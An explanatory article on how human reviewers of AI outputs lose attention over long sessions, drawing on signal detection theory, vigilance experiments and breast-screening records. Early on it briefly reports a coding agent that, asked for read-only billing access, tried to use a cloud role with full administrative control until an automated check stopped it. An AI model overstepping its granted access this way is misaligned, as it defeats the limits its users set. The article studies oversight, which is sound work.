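# Human review of AI outputs over long sessions: lapses of attention, misread numbers and responsibility for sign-off

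## What a person checking AI output has to do

In human review of AI outputs, a person, called the reviewer here, accepts, corrects or rejects each output before it takes effect. Policy documents often call this arrangement a "human in the loop". Many organisations also require sign-off, a recorded approval by a named person that allows an output to be used. Langer, Baum and Schlicker note in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (2024) that legislation and ethical guidelines around the world call for effective human oversight where the stakes are high, to reduce the harm from inaccurate or unfair outputs.

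The work is often repetitive. A reviewer may see hundreds of outputs in a day, most of them right, and has to find the few that are wrong. Psychologists have studied people watching for rare events since the 1940s, and inspectors in factories and hospitals have done similar work for longer. How much of this research and experience applies to AI review depends on the job.

### Four review jobs

An agent is an AI system that acts on a computer, such as by running commands and changing files. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can stop before an action and ask the developer to approve it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked for read-only access to billing data and the agent tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control of the account, but an automated check stopped it. A human reviewer would have had to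 notice that the role in the command went far beyond the request, probably while thinking about something else, because the prompts come in the middle of other work. Users approve 97% of these prompts. This approval rate does not measure error prevalence, the share of reviewed outputs that are wrong, and Anthropic, which offers the automated check as the alternative to manual approval, does not report how many commands in ordinary use were dangerous.

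Editing a drafted message is slower and looks more like ordinary writing. Suppose a language model drafts a clinic's reply to a patient who wants to know when to restart a medicine after a tooth extraction. The draft is polite and well organised, but it gives three days when the patient's notes give one day. The nurse who edits it will probably change something, such as a greeting or a clumsy sentence, whether or not she notices the wrong number. How common errors are therefore depends on what counts as an error. Small faults are common and dangerous ones are presumably much rarer, and a reviewer can correct the small faults and still miss a dangerous one.

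In the third job, software reads invoices or reports and fills in a table, and a clerk checks the table. Suppose the invoice shows 12,450.00 and the table shows 124,500. This is an out-by-ten error, which means a number is wrong by a factor of ten or more because of a misplaced decimal point or a wrong count of zeros. Since 124,500 doesn't look odd by itself, the clerk has to compare it with the source or know roughly what such an invoice should come to. The clerk can also handle a number without taking it in. In *Ironies of Automation*, an essay on people who supervise industrial plant, Bainbridge (1983) remarked that operators who must keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

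The last job is reading an image that software has already marked, such as a breast scan on which a program has circled one spot. The program can circle healthy tissue or leave a tumour unmarked. Most screening scans show no cancer, so unmarked tumours are rare, while false marks may turn up every few scans. A circle also draws the radiologist's eye to one part of the image, and a tumour may be in another.

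The table gives the usual form of each job. An employer can change most of these conditions.

| Job | Pace | Error prevalence | What stays in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving an agent's commands | The agent sets when prompts arrive, dozens or hundreds a day; the reviewer sets how long each one takes | Probably low for dangerous commands | The command, until the reviewer answers; not always the files or accounts it would change |
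| Editing a drafted message | The reviewer sets it | High for small faults, low for dangerous ones | The whole draft; the facts behind it only if the reviewer opens them |
| Checking extracted figures | The reviewer sets it, often against a quota | Low on clean documents, higher on poor scans | The figure; the source too, if the display puts them side by side |
| Reading a marked image | The reviewer sets it, often against a waiting list | Low for missed disease in screening, possibly high for false marks | The image and the marks |

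All four are forms of self-paced review, in which the item stays in view and the reviewer decides when to move on. In the classic laboratory task, the signal appears only briefly, and an observer who misses it cannot go back. A radiologist whose attention lapses for ten seconds can look again, but she can also move on too soon, a mistake that the laboratory task hardly allows.

The jobs also tire people in different ways. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, a commentary on the psychology of AI supervision, Hallsworth distinguishes the burden of verifying too much demanding material from the loss of vigilance that comes with too little stimulation. He argues that the two call for almost opposite responses and can affect the same person on the same day. Editing drafts for hours is closer to the first problem, and routinely approving scans or transactions that a model has already sorted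 is closer to the second.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Flagging a wrong output is a hit, letting one pass is a miss, and flagging a correct output is a false alarm. Two rates describe the reviewer's whole performance. The hit rate H is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags.

Neither rate alone shows how good the reviewer is, since anyone can reach a hit rate of 100% by flagging everything. Signal detection theory therefore treats the reviewer's ability to recognize wrong outputs separately from their readiness to flag. Each output seems wrong to the reviewer to some degree, and the reviewer flags every output that exceeds some threshold. Wrong outputs seem more wrong on average, but some correct outputs look suspicious and some wrong ones look fine. Langer and colleagues apply this theory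 to the oversight of AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) does too, and the first condition it lists for successful monitoring is that the person can notice the relevant cues and tell them apart.

Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impression of wrong outputs and that of correct ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those two averages. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

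d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies below a point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1. Similarly, z(0.16) is about −1 and z(0.023) is about −2. In Excel, the function is NORM.S.INV. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones. A positive c means the reviewer wants more evidence before flagging, and a negative c means the reviewer flags readily.

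The table below shows a reviewer checking 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong and 980 correct. The first row uses the same rates as an example about memory for faces in Wixted's *Signal Detection Theory* (2026). The other two rows show two ways the reviewer's performance might have declined some hours later.

| State of the reviewer | H | F | d′ | c | Errors missed | Needless flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
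| At the start | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 | about 3 | about 157 |
| Stricter criterion | 50% | 2.3% | 2 | 1 | 10 | about 23 |
| Lower sensitivity | 50% | 16% | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | about 157 |

In the second row, the reviewer can still tell wrong outputs from correct ones as well as before but has become reluctant to object. In the third row, d′ has halved because wrong outputs now look more like correct ones. The criterion c also changes, to 0.5, although the reviewer treats correct outputs exactly as before. This happens because the formula measures c from the midpoint between the two averages, which has shifted.

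Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is a poor measure of how well a person checks outputs. It rises from 84% in the first row to about 97% in the second, even though the number of missed errors triples. A person who approved all 1,000 outputs without reading them would score 98%.

### Why the two declines need different remedies

A manager who counts only missed errors sees ten in both cases. If the criterion has moved, the reviewer can still tell errors from correct output, and the task is to change how readily the reviewer flags them. Wixted lists instructions and incentives among the things that can move a criterion. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research on juries in which the definition of reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty from innocent defendants. A reminder of the harm a missed error does might therefore bring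 the reviewer in the second row back to the first. The reviewer would then catch about seven more errors but raise some 134 more needless flags, or roughly 20 for each extra error caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does.

The same reminder works poorly when sensitivity has fallen. With a d′ of 1, the reviewer can return to a hit rate of 84% only by flagging half of the correct outputs (490). Anything that makes wrong outputs easier to distinguish from correct ones would help, such as the source document beside the extracted figure, a clearer image, better training, or a rest if attention has failed. Stanislaw and Todorov discuss factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. They attribute the fall mostly to the criterion, but add that remedies based on this diagnosis would fail if declining sensitivity were the cause. The diagnosis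 is disputed, and Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the disagreement to two 1963 studies that reached opposite conclusions.

A criterion can also shift towards flagging too much. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check another assistant's recommendations, and varied how much detail the assistant gave about its own checking. The models caught over 99% of the planted errors throughout, but in the most susceptible model, false alarms on correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96% as the assistant's account grew longer. These results can't be applied to human reviewers, because the study tested only models. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares two ways of presenting AI advice to people and reports that similar performance can conceal a shift in how much evidence users want, and that experts are not immune.

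A third way to reach ten misses is to stop reading some of the items. Suppose the reviewer from the first row reads 60% of the outputs as carefully as ever and approves the rest unread. The hit rate falls to about 50% and the false-alarm rate to just under 10%, so d′ is about 1.3 and c is about 0.65. By these measures, the reviewer has lost sensitivity and become stricter, but neither is true for the items they read. Klein and Feltmate warn that lapses of attention during a watch are hard to distinguish from a combination of the other two declines. Lapses seem the most likely of the three for approval prompts, which a developer can dismiss without reading.

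The formulas apply only if a reviewer's impressions of wrong and correct outputs both follow bell curves with the same spread, and yes-or-no decisions alone are not enough to test this. Review logs also tend to contain few wrong outputs. If there are 20, one more miss lowers the hit rate by five percentage points, and if the reviewer catches all 20, d′ cannot be computed because z(1) is infinite. A common correction is to add 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the counts of wrong and correct outputs.

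### Trust in the machine

Some misses come more from the reviewer's trust in the system than from time spent reviewing. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other available evidence. Automation complacency is lax monitoring of a system that the person assumes is working. Researchers had mostly treated the two separately until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of both and explained them together in terms of attention. They found that complacency arises when a person has several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for attention.

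A developer who approves a command without reading it because the last fifty were harmless is showing complacency. A clerk who sees 12,450.00 on the invoice but keeps the software's figure of 124,500, assuming there must be a reason for the difference, is showing automation bias. In signal detection terms, complacency is most like the case of the unread items above, and automation bias is most like a stricter criterion for contradicting the machine. Displaying the source beside the figure would help neither of them much, because the developer is not looking and the clerk has already seen the source.

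Bainbridge argued that engineers automate what they can and leave people the remainder, much of which is watching the automatic system for faults. Citing laboratory work from the 1940s, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She also argued that the computer is given the job because it does it better, so the person checking it may have no way of knowing whether a given decision is right, and can judge only whether it seems acceptable. Skills that the operator no longer practises also fade, and those skills are needed when the system fails.

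How far this applies to AI review depends on the job. Bainbridge was writing about process plants and flight decks, where conditions change by the second, and her half-hour figure comes from tasks with signals that appeared only briefly. The clerk with an invoice can check a figure completely, because comparing two numbers is easier than extracting them from a thousand scans. The argument about competence applies more strongly to a radiologist if the program reads scans better than she does, and to a developer checking a command he could not have written.

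### Sessions and shifts

"Hours of reviewing" can mean the length of a session, which is continuous work since the last break, or of a shift, which is the whole period of duty. An eight-hour shift with a break after every hour has shorter sessions than a three-hour shift without breaks. Time on task is the number of hours or items since the last break.

In the early experiments that Klein and Feltmate describe, people detected less as the watch went on (the vigilance decrement), and a half-hour break or even a telephone call reduced or removed this decline. Feedback on performance also helped, but urging people to pay special attention had no effect. If reviewers behave in the same way, a decline within a session should largely reverse after a rest, whereas tiredness from a long day or a bad night would remain. Sign-off records often include the time of day but not breaks, so these records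 alone can't show how long a reviewer had been working since the last break when they missed an error.

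## Laboratory experiments on watching for rare errors

During the Second World War, radar operators on British patrol aircraft kept missing German submarines, although they were well trained and had good reason to find them. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. His experiments are the source of the half-hour limit that Bainbridge cited, and of much of what people still say about watching for rare events.

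### Mackworth's clock test

*Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, by Shalev, describes a simple imitation of the radar operator's job that Mackworth built. A six-inch pointer moved round a plain white surface like a clock hand, in small jumps, one every second. Occasionally it made a jump of double length, which the observer had to report by pressing a key. There were 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, or 1% of all jumps, and each was over in less than a second. The observer sat alone, as a radar operator would.

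Sessions lasted one or two hours. In the two-hour sessions, observers did considerably better in the first half hour than in any later one. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in the National Academies book *Workload Transition*, puts the drop in accuracy at about 10% after half an hour, with a slower decline afterwards. Broadbent's *Perception and Communication* (1958) reports that Mackworth found the same pattern with a simulated radar screen and with tones, and that RAF records of submarine detections showed a similar rapid fall during real watches.

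Mackworth also found ways to prevent the decline. When two observers alternated every half hour, performance stayed roughly constant, so half an hour away from the clock was enough for a full recovery. When he telephoned the observer after an hour to ask for an even better effort, performance returned to its starting level but faded again after another half hour. Shalev adds that observers who were waiting for the call did worse overall. Performance held up for the full two hours when a loudspeaker told the observer after each double jump whether he had caught or missed it. It also held up when observers took benzedrine, a stimulant. Telling observers to be especially alert while an aircraft on a second display crossed a danger zone made no difference.

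An employer would find the feedback hard to copy. The experimenter could give it only because he knew where every signal was. In AI review, nobody knows at the time where the errors are, except for those the employer has planted.

Broadbent describes several experiments in which other psychologists varied the clock test. Whittenburg, Ross and Andrews kept observers continually active by having them press an extra key for every ordinary jump, but performance declined as before. Clicking "approve" on every correct output is much the same task, so the click alone probably does little to maintain attention. Fraser noticed that his observers' performance did not decline in the usual way and suspected this was because he had stayed in the room. He tested the idea with a different task and found that his presence sharply improved performance.

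According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the decline in performance on such tasks is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15. In especially demanding tasks it can begin within the first few minutes. These figures are group averages, and Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that individual observers' records rarely follow the smooth group curve. A rota based on that curve would relieve some people too late and others too early.

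### Criterion or sensitivity

Early researchers paid little attention to false alarms. When psychologists began to analyse them in the early 1960s, they could ask whether observers had become less able to recognise the signal or only less willing to report it. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that observers had adopted a stricter criterion for reporting it while their sensitivity stayed the same. In the same year, J. Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell in observers watching a clock whose hand moved steadily and occasionally paused.

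Both findings held up in further experiments. Broadbent and Gregory found no loss of sensitivity in 1965, when observers judged flashes of light that came every 3.5 seconds, while observers still lost sensitivity with J. Mackworth and Taylor's clock. Klein and Feltmate point out that the hit rate did not fall in Broadbent and Gregory's 1963 experiment, so there was no decrement to explain. They also note that observers responded about every five seconds in J. Mackworth and Taylor's experiment, but about once a minute or less in Broadbent and Gregory's.

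Parasuraman and Davies (1977), in *A Taxonomic Analysis of Vigilance Performance*, sorted earlier experiments by how fast the items came and by whether observers had to compare them with something in memory. They proposed that sensitivity declines only when items come fast and the comparison relies on memory, a rule that reconciled most of the results. In a successive task, the observer has to remember what a normal item is like, as when two lights are both slightly dimmer than usual. In a simultaneous task, everything needed for the judgement is present at once, as when one of two lights is dimmer than the other. Swets, who summarised the analysis in the same volume of conference papers, put the boundary between low and high event rates at one item every 2.5 seconds.

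In 1979 Parasuraman revisited the rule and added that even fast successive tasks did not always produce a loss of sensitivity. He also tested the rule with sounds, which came 15 or 30 times a minute for 45 minutes. In the simultaneous task, listeners had to detect a tone inside a burst of noise. In the successive task, they heard a tone every time and had to notice when it was slightly louder. Hits and false alarms both became rarer in all four combinations of task and speed, as they would if listeners had become stricter about what they reported. Sensitivity fell only in the successive task at the fast rate.

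The same distinction applies to the layout of a review screen. A clerk who sees an invoice beside the extracted figure has a simultaneous task. The task is successive if he has to open the invoice in another window and remember the number, or recall what such invoices usually come to. In either case he is likely to spend more than 2.5 seconds on each figure, unless he is under a severe quota.

### The meta-analysis by See and colleagues

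See and colleagues (1995) examined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. For each condition, they divided the loss of sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch by a measure of random variation in the scores. The mean was 0.71. Most conditions showed a loss, including many in which Parasuraman and Davies's rule predicted none.

They also separated sensory tasks, in which the signal is a physical change such as a brighter flash, from cognitive tasks, which use symbols such as letters and digits. In one cognitive task, observers watched for a zero in a series of blurred digits. The table shows the average loss of sensitivity as Klein and Feltmate reprint it, with the number of conditions in brackets.

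| Comparison | Event rate | Sensory stimuli | Symbolic stimuli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Low | 0.91 (7) | 0.00 (1) |
| Simultaneous | High | 0.74 (30) | 0.47 (30) |
| Successive | Low | 0.38 (15) | 0.78 (3) |
| Successive | High | 0.72 (45) | 0.76 (5) |

These entries add up to 136 conditions, not 138, and their average weighted by number of conditions is about 0.64. The overall figure of 0.71 must therefore come from a different weighting or an error in the table.

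The symbolic column is more relevant to people who check text and figures, but its data are limited. Thirty of its 39 conditions are fast simultaneous tasks, in which the loss was smaller than with sensory stimuli. See and colleagues estimated that for simultaneous tasks with symbols, the loss rose from almost nothing at the slowest rates to about 0.5 at the fastest. Comparing a figure with a source beside it is such a task, so a clerk working at an ordinary pace should lose little sensitivity. When observers had to compare symbols with something in memory, the loss was large at both speeds, though only eight conditions tested this. These values can't be converted directly into numbers of missed errors, because each depends on how much the scores in an experiment varied.

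### Recent challenges

Thomson and colleagues argue that much of the apparent loss of sensitivity in modern experiments is an artefact. Observers in short, easy tasks hardly ever raise false alarms. If they become stricter about what they report, their hits fall, but their false alarms are already close to zero and can't fall much further. The formula for d′, the measure of sensitivity, then gives a lower value even if sensitivity hasn't changed.

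Thomson and colleagues asked people to watch a series of words and respond to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, the series also contained the names of other creatures, which tempted people into false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to fall over time when the calculation included every word. When it compared only the four-legged animals with the tempting alternatives, people had become stricter about when to respond but no less sensitive. Fraulini and colleagues replied that Thomson and colleagues had passed over large parts of the literature. Klein and Feltmate agree and think it unwarranted to reject sensitivity loss in all vigilance tasks, but they accept that a stricter criterion or periods of inattention can make sensitivity seem to fall when it hasn't.

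Some researchers have tried to measure inattention directly by varying the strength of the signal. A person with low sensitivity misses mainly weak signals, while a person whose attention has lapsed misses strong ones too. The first study to use this method on the vigilance decrement found that, over time, sensitivity fell, the criterion became stricter and lapses became more frequent. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, later studies found good evidence only for the stricter criterion and the increase in lapses.

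In two recent conference posters from one laboratory, the way performance changed over time depended on the task. Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (2025), in *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, had 56 people watch a stream of images, most of them shown for 800 milliseconds, and respond to any that lasted 1,200. Over time, people's criterion became stricter and their sensitivity fell. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, used durations of 1,640 and 2,040 milliseconds and had people judge every image "short" or "long". People's criterion again became stricter, but their sensitivity did not change measurably. They also left more images unanswered as time went on, though this did not account for the shift in criterion.

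Sensitivity might have held up in the 2026 experiment because the pace was slower or because participants had to answer every time, since the laboratory changed both. Like a reviewer who has to approve or reject each output, the participants had to respond to every item, and they still caught fewer targets as the session went on.

The evidence for a stricter criterion is much firmer than the evidence for lower sensitivity. Swets had reached a similar view after reviewing experiments from the 1960s and 1970s. In those experiments, a change in criterion almost always accounted for at least part of the decline in hits, and when sensitivity fell significantly, it fell by about 20%. A real loss of sensitivity remains plausible in fast tasks that rely on memory.

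### Why performance declines

Signal detection theory describes these changes but doesn't explain them. According to one theory, paying attention to a dull display is hard work and uses up a limited mental resource faster than it recovers. Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments in which more demanding tasks produced steeper declines, and others in which lack of sleep made the decline worse.

Other psychologists blame boredom, arguing that the task demands so little that people begin to do it mindlessly or think about something else. People do report more wandering thoughts as a session goes on, and in some experiments they did better when the task was more varied or when they also had another task. One study found that performance declined under light and heavy mental load but not under moderate load, so both theories could be right in different conditions. Later work has not always reproduced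 this result.

According to the opportunity-cost theory, people keep weighing the benefit of continuing a task against the benefit of doing something else, usually without being aware of it. As a task goes on with little reward, further effort seems less and less worthwhile, even though no mental resource has been used up. A related theory also treats mental resources as constant but holds that people gradually lose control over them, so more go to wandering thoughts and fewer to the task.

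After Mackworth's telephone call, the observer returned to full efficiency without any rest. This is hard to explain with the theory of depleted resources, because it suggests that the ability was still there. Defenders of the theory could reply that people keep a reserve for short bursts of effort. One proposal is that this reserve is glycogen, a form of sugar stored in the cells that support neurons, but there is little direct evidence for this so far.

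A clearer test would interrupt people at the same point in a session and give some a rest, some a different but equally demanding task, and some a reward for accuracy. If a general resource has run down, only the rest should restore performance for long. If people are bored, changing tasks should work about as well as resting. If the effort no longer seems worthwhile, the reward should also work, as long as it is offered. So far, rewards have improved performance only briefly. Whether an employer should shorten sessions, vary the work or reward accuracy depends on which theory is correct.

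Another theory specifically concerns the criterion. People may begin a session expecting more signals than there are, then demand more evidence as they learn how rare the signals are. Klein and Feltmate report that an analysis of 30 published studies strongly supported this. Broadbent had doubts, because people's performance declined again when they came back a few days later, although they should by then have known how rare the signals were. The performance of experienced radar operators and factory inspectors also declined during their watches. He thought expectations explained average performance better than they explained the decline.

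### Errors missed because they are rare

A reviewer can also do badly from the first item. Broadbent describes experiments in which observers detected a larger share of signals when signals were more frequent. Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) showed observers a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report any disk slightly larger than the rest. As the share of rows with a larger disk rose from 2% to 36%, hits and false alarms both increased, so observers had become more willing to report one.

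This is partly a reasonable response to the odds. Suppose a reviewer wants to make as few wrong decisions as possible and treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If p is the error prevalence and ln the natural logarithm, the best criterion is

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

A reviewer with a d′ of 2 who tries to be right as often as possible would set the criterion, c, at 0 when the prevalence of errors is 50%, and would catch 84% of them. At a prevalence of 2%, c rises to about 1.95 and the reviewer catches only 17%. In a batch of 1,000 outputs with 20 errors, this reviewer would miss about 17 errors and raise one or two needless flags, making about 18 wrong decisions in all. A reviewer who kept c at 0 would miss about three errors but make about 160 wrong decisions. An alert and conscientious reviewer who aims for the fewest wrong decisions can therefore miss most errors. For 0 to be the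 best criterion at this prevalence, a miss would have to count as 49 times as bad as a needless flag.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, measured the effect by asking people to look for a tool among pictures of other objects. When half of the displays contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when 10% of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Each display stayed in view until the person answered, so people had time to find the tools, but they gave up sooner when tools were rare.

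Some of the misses may have been slips of the hand by people used to answering "no". Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, let people correct their last answer and found that the effect of rarity largely disappeared. Wolfe and colleagues (2007), in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, found that the effect persisted through a series of experiments and came from a change in people's criterion (how much evidence they needed to answer "yes") rather than in their sensitivity. Several attempts to make people less strict failed, but short periods of retraining with frequent targets and full feedback worked. People then kept a less strict criterion when targets were rare and feedback had stopped.

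Older vigilance experiments had similar results. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several in which observers who had trained with frequent signals later did better than others, whether signals in the test were frequent or rare. An employer could try this by starting a session with a batch in which many outputs contain planted errors and telling reviewers immediately what they missed. An undo button for the last approval would be even cheaper, but would help only with slips that the reviewer notices.

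### What the experiments predict for AI review

According to Klein and Feltmate, Broadbent concluded in *Decision and Stress* (1971) that the effect of time on task depends on how signals are presented. Sensitivity falls when items come fast, and observers become more reluctant to report a signal when brief signals come slowly. Detections do not decline when a signal stays in view. Most AI output stays on the screen until the reviewer decides, so the steep fall that Mackworth found should not occur.

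Fraser's experiments support this conclusion. His observers watched circles on a screen and had to spot the occasional one of a different size. Their performance declined when each circle was visible for one second, but not when it was visible for more than two. Broadbent had people watch twenty dials for a dangerous reading that stayed until they responded, and they were no slower at the end than at the beginning. Adams, however, found that signal duration affected overall performance but had no significant effect on the decline. The performance of Mackworth's observers also declined on his simulated radar screen, even though each signal lasted four seconds. Broadbent suggested that this was because signals could appear anywhere on the screen, so observers might not look at the right place in time.

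*A Comparison of the Vigilance Performance of Men and Women* (Thackray, Touchstone and Bailey, 1978) reports an experiment closer to the work of checking figures. For two hours, 52 people watched a simulated air traffic control screen with 16 aircraft, each labelled with its altitude and speed. Ten times in each half hour, one altitude changed to a value far above the normal range and stayed there for up to a minute. People missed only three of the 2,080 changes. But they took longer to notice them as the session went on, and their slowest responses lengthened the most, which suggests lapses of attention.

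In this task a lapse only delayed detection, because the wrong altitude was still on the screen when the person looked again. A reviewer who has already clicked "approve" doesn't get a second look. If reviewers have to keep up a fixed pace, the delays that Thackray and colleagues measured could become missed errors. The wrong altitudes were also easy to see, whereas a wrong invoice total, such as 124,500, can stay on the screen all afternoon without anyone suspecting it.

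Performance can also be poor throughout a session without getting worse. Broadbent describes experiments by Elliott in which listeners did not decline during the session, but needed much louder sounds throughout than people who were expecting a sound. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that when observers watched complex displays with up to 36 places to check, their performance hardly declined over several hours, but they were far from catching every signal. A manager who found no difference between the first and last hours of a session could not conclude that the reviewers were catching most errors.

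The psychologist Hancock argues that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, where experimenters impose a monitoring task that nobody would choose. Hemmerich and colleagues answer that it also appears in studies of automated driving and military surveillance. They also cite evidence that people do better when they control the pace, as most reviewers do.

Approving an agent's commands resembles the clock test more than the other three review jobs do. The agent determines when a prompt appears, and dangerous commands are probably rare. But each command is held until the developer answers, and the developer is usually busy with something else. If the developer instead had to watch a scrolling log and intervene, the job would be very close to Mackworth's, because a dangerous action would soon be out of sight and might already be complete.

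Reading marked images is more like the search for tools, because the radiologist has to search a complicated picture for something that is nearly always absent. The experiments therefore predict that she will miss tumours from the start of a session, not mainly towards its end. In a study of mammogram reading that Hemmerich and colleagues cite, sensitivity did not decline over time.

A clerk's ability to spot errors in extracted figures should also decline little if the source is beside each figure and he has time to compare them. If the documents are clean and errors are rare, he is still likely to become reluctant to flag errors, and more likely to move on too soon. Poor scans may harm his attention less because they give him errors to find.

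Editing drafted messages resembles the laboratory task least. The nurse is reading and rewriting rather than waiting for an error to appear, and she constantly finds small faults. That might keep her ready to object to a wrong number of days, or it might use up the attention she needs to notice it. The experiments don't show which happens, because people in nearly all of them had only one kind of error to look for.

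## Records of working inspectors over long sessions

Breast screening is one of the few inspection jobs where researchers can later find out what the inspectors missed. Software logs the time of each decision, and if a reader misses a cancer, the woman often comes back with symptoms within a few years. Readers also set their own pace and mostly choose their own breaks, so their records are a better guide to self-paced review than Mackworth's clock test.

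### Breast screening in England

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed the records of 1,069,566 women screened at 46 English centres over a year from 2012. The 360 readers were radiologists, breast clinicians and specially qualified radiographers, who each had to read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year. Screening found cancer in 8,761 women, and doctors diagnosed another 2,046 from symptoms within three years. Two readers examined each woman's images, but the analysis used only the first reader's decisions because the second reader could see the first reader's decisions at most centres.

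The researchers counted any gap of 20 minutes or more between decisions as a break and numbered the cases after each break. Over the next 200 women, neither the number of cancers found per thousand nor the hit rate (which doctors call "sensitivity" and which is not the same as d′) changed measurably, but readers recalled fewer women for further tests and spent less time on each case.

| Case since the last break | Women recalled | Mean reading time |
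|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100th | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200th | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

The median reading time was 36 seconds per woman, so a typical reader took about two hours to read 200 cases. Readers found about as many cancers late in a session as early, so the drop in recalls came almost entirely from fewer false alarms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues calculate that in a programme screening 2 million women a year, the difference between the first and last rates comes to 28,400 unnecessary recalls. Fewer women would actually be recalled, because this figure is based on one reader's recommendations, and a third person or a panel settles disagreements between the two readers.

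In signal detection terms, d′ stayed level while the criterion became stricter. The authors explain this with a model in which a reader judges suspicious spots one at a time and stops when more searching no longer seems worthwhile. As the session goes on, readers want more evidence before they recall a woman, and they stop searching sooner. They should therefore miss some cancers. The authors suggest that experts miss few this way because they can sometimes tell within a quarter of a second that a mammogram looks abnormal, and this first impression guides the rest of their search.

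The data are consistent with a modest decline in detection. For every five further women read, the odds of finding a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 women, that compounds to a fall of about 8%, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. After half an hour, or about 50 women, the largest fall inside the interval is 6%, less than the drop of about 10% on Mackworth's clock.

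### Testing the result with reversed lists

Recall would also fall during a session if the most suspicious mammograms came first. The researchers could test this because their data came from a randomised trial with a different purpose. According to the trial's protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, both readers normally go through a list of 30 to 50 women in the same order. If both lose concentration towards the end, they do so on the same women. In half of the trial, the second reader therefore used the opposite order. Reversing the order did not lead to more cancers being found, but the trial produced about half a million readings in each direction.

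Recall rates fell and readers sped up as they worked through the list, whether they started at the top or the bottom. The effect must have come from the reader's progress through the list rather than from the women on it, because if the women at the top had looked more suspicious, recall would have risen for readers who finished there. This comparison covers roughly the first 60 cases, since few lists were much longer.

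Differences between readers might also explain the decline. If readers who work for hours without a break also read quickly and recall few women, they would account for most of the late cases, and recall would seem to fall even if no individual reader changed. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues repeated the analysis using only sessions above a minimum length, and found the same decline in recall and reading time whichever minimum length they used.

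Neither test accounts for readers choosing when to stop. A reader who feels tired after 70 women can take a break and return rested to the cases she would otherwise have read badly. The records cover trained people who can leave the work at will, so they don't show how the same people would perform in the second hour of a session they could not leave, or how a nurse with no training in the task would perform when checking drafted messages between patients.

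### The case against compulsory breaks

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues oppose limits on continuous viewing in breast screening. They want centres to let readers examine up to 200 women in a row if they wish, choose their own breaks and work with as few interruptions as possible, because recall rises again after a break, and rises more after a long one. Readers who had been away for at least eight hours began by recalling 5% of women, compared with 4.7% when the analysis also included breaks as short as 20 minutes. A compulsory break would therefore lead to more false alarms without, on this evidence, any extra cancers being detected. Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012), in *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, found a similar pattern in four years of records from one centre, where recall was 2.3% higher in the first ten cases after a break of over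 an hour than in the next ten.

The argument is good on false alarms but weaker on cancers, because an 8% fall in detection would fit the data, and many people would accept a good number of needless recalls to avoid that. It also supports letting people choose how long they work, so an employer could not cite it to justify a rota of two-hour sessions without breaks.

### The Norwegian records

Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, reached a less reassuring conclusion from 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists in the Norwegian screening programme between 2012 and 2018. Each radiologist in the programme scores a woman's mammograms from 1 to 5, and if any score is 2 or more, the mammograms go to a meeting that decides whether to recall her. The researchers counted a score of 2 or more as a flag and a 15-minute gap between readings as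 a break.

In the raw figures, radiologists flagged 93.2% of the known cancers in the first three cases after a break, but only 83.7% beyond the 66th case. Part of this gap arose because, if a radiographer or the first reader had seen something worrying, a colleague sometimes told the next radiologist, who then read that case first. Among mammograms that were the only one read between two breaks, cancers were about 11 times as common as average. Backmann and colleagues therefore left the first three cases out of their statistical models, which also adjusted for the time of day, the day of the week and differences between radiologists.

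A smaller decline remained. The hit and false-alarm rates below come from those models, and d′ and c follow from the formulas given earlier.

| Case since the last break | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 100th | 86.9% | 4.5% | 2.82 | 0.29 |
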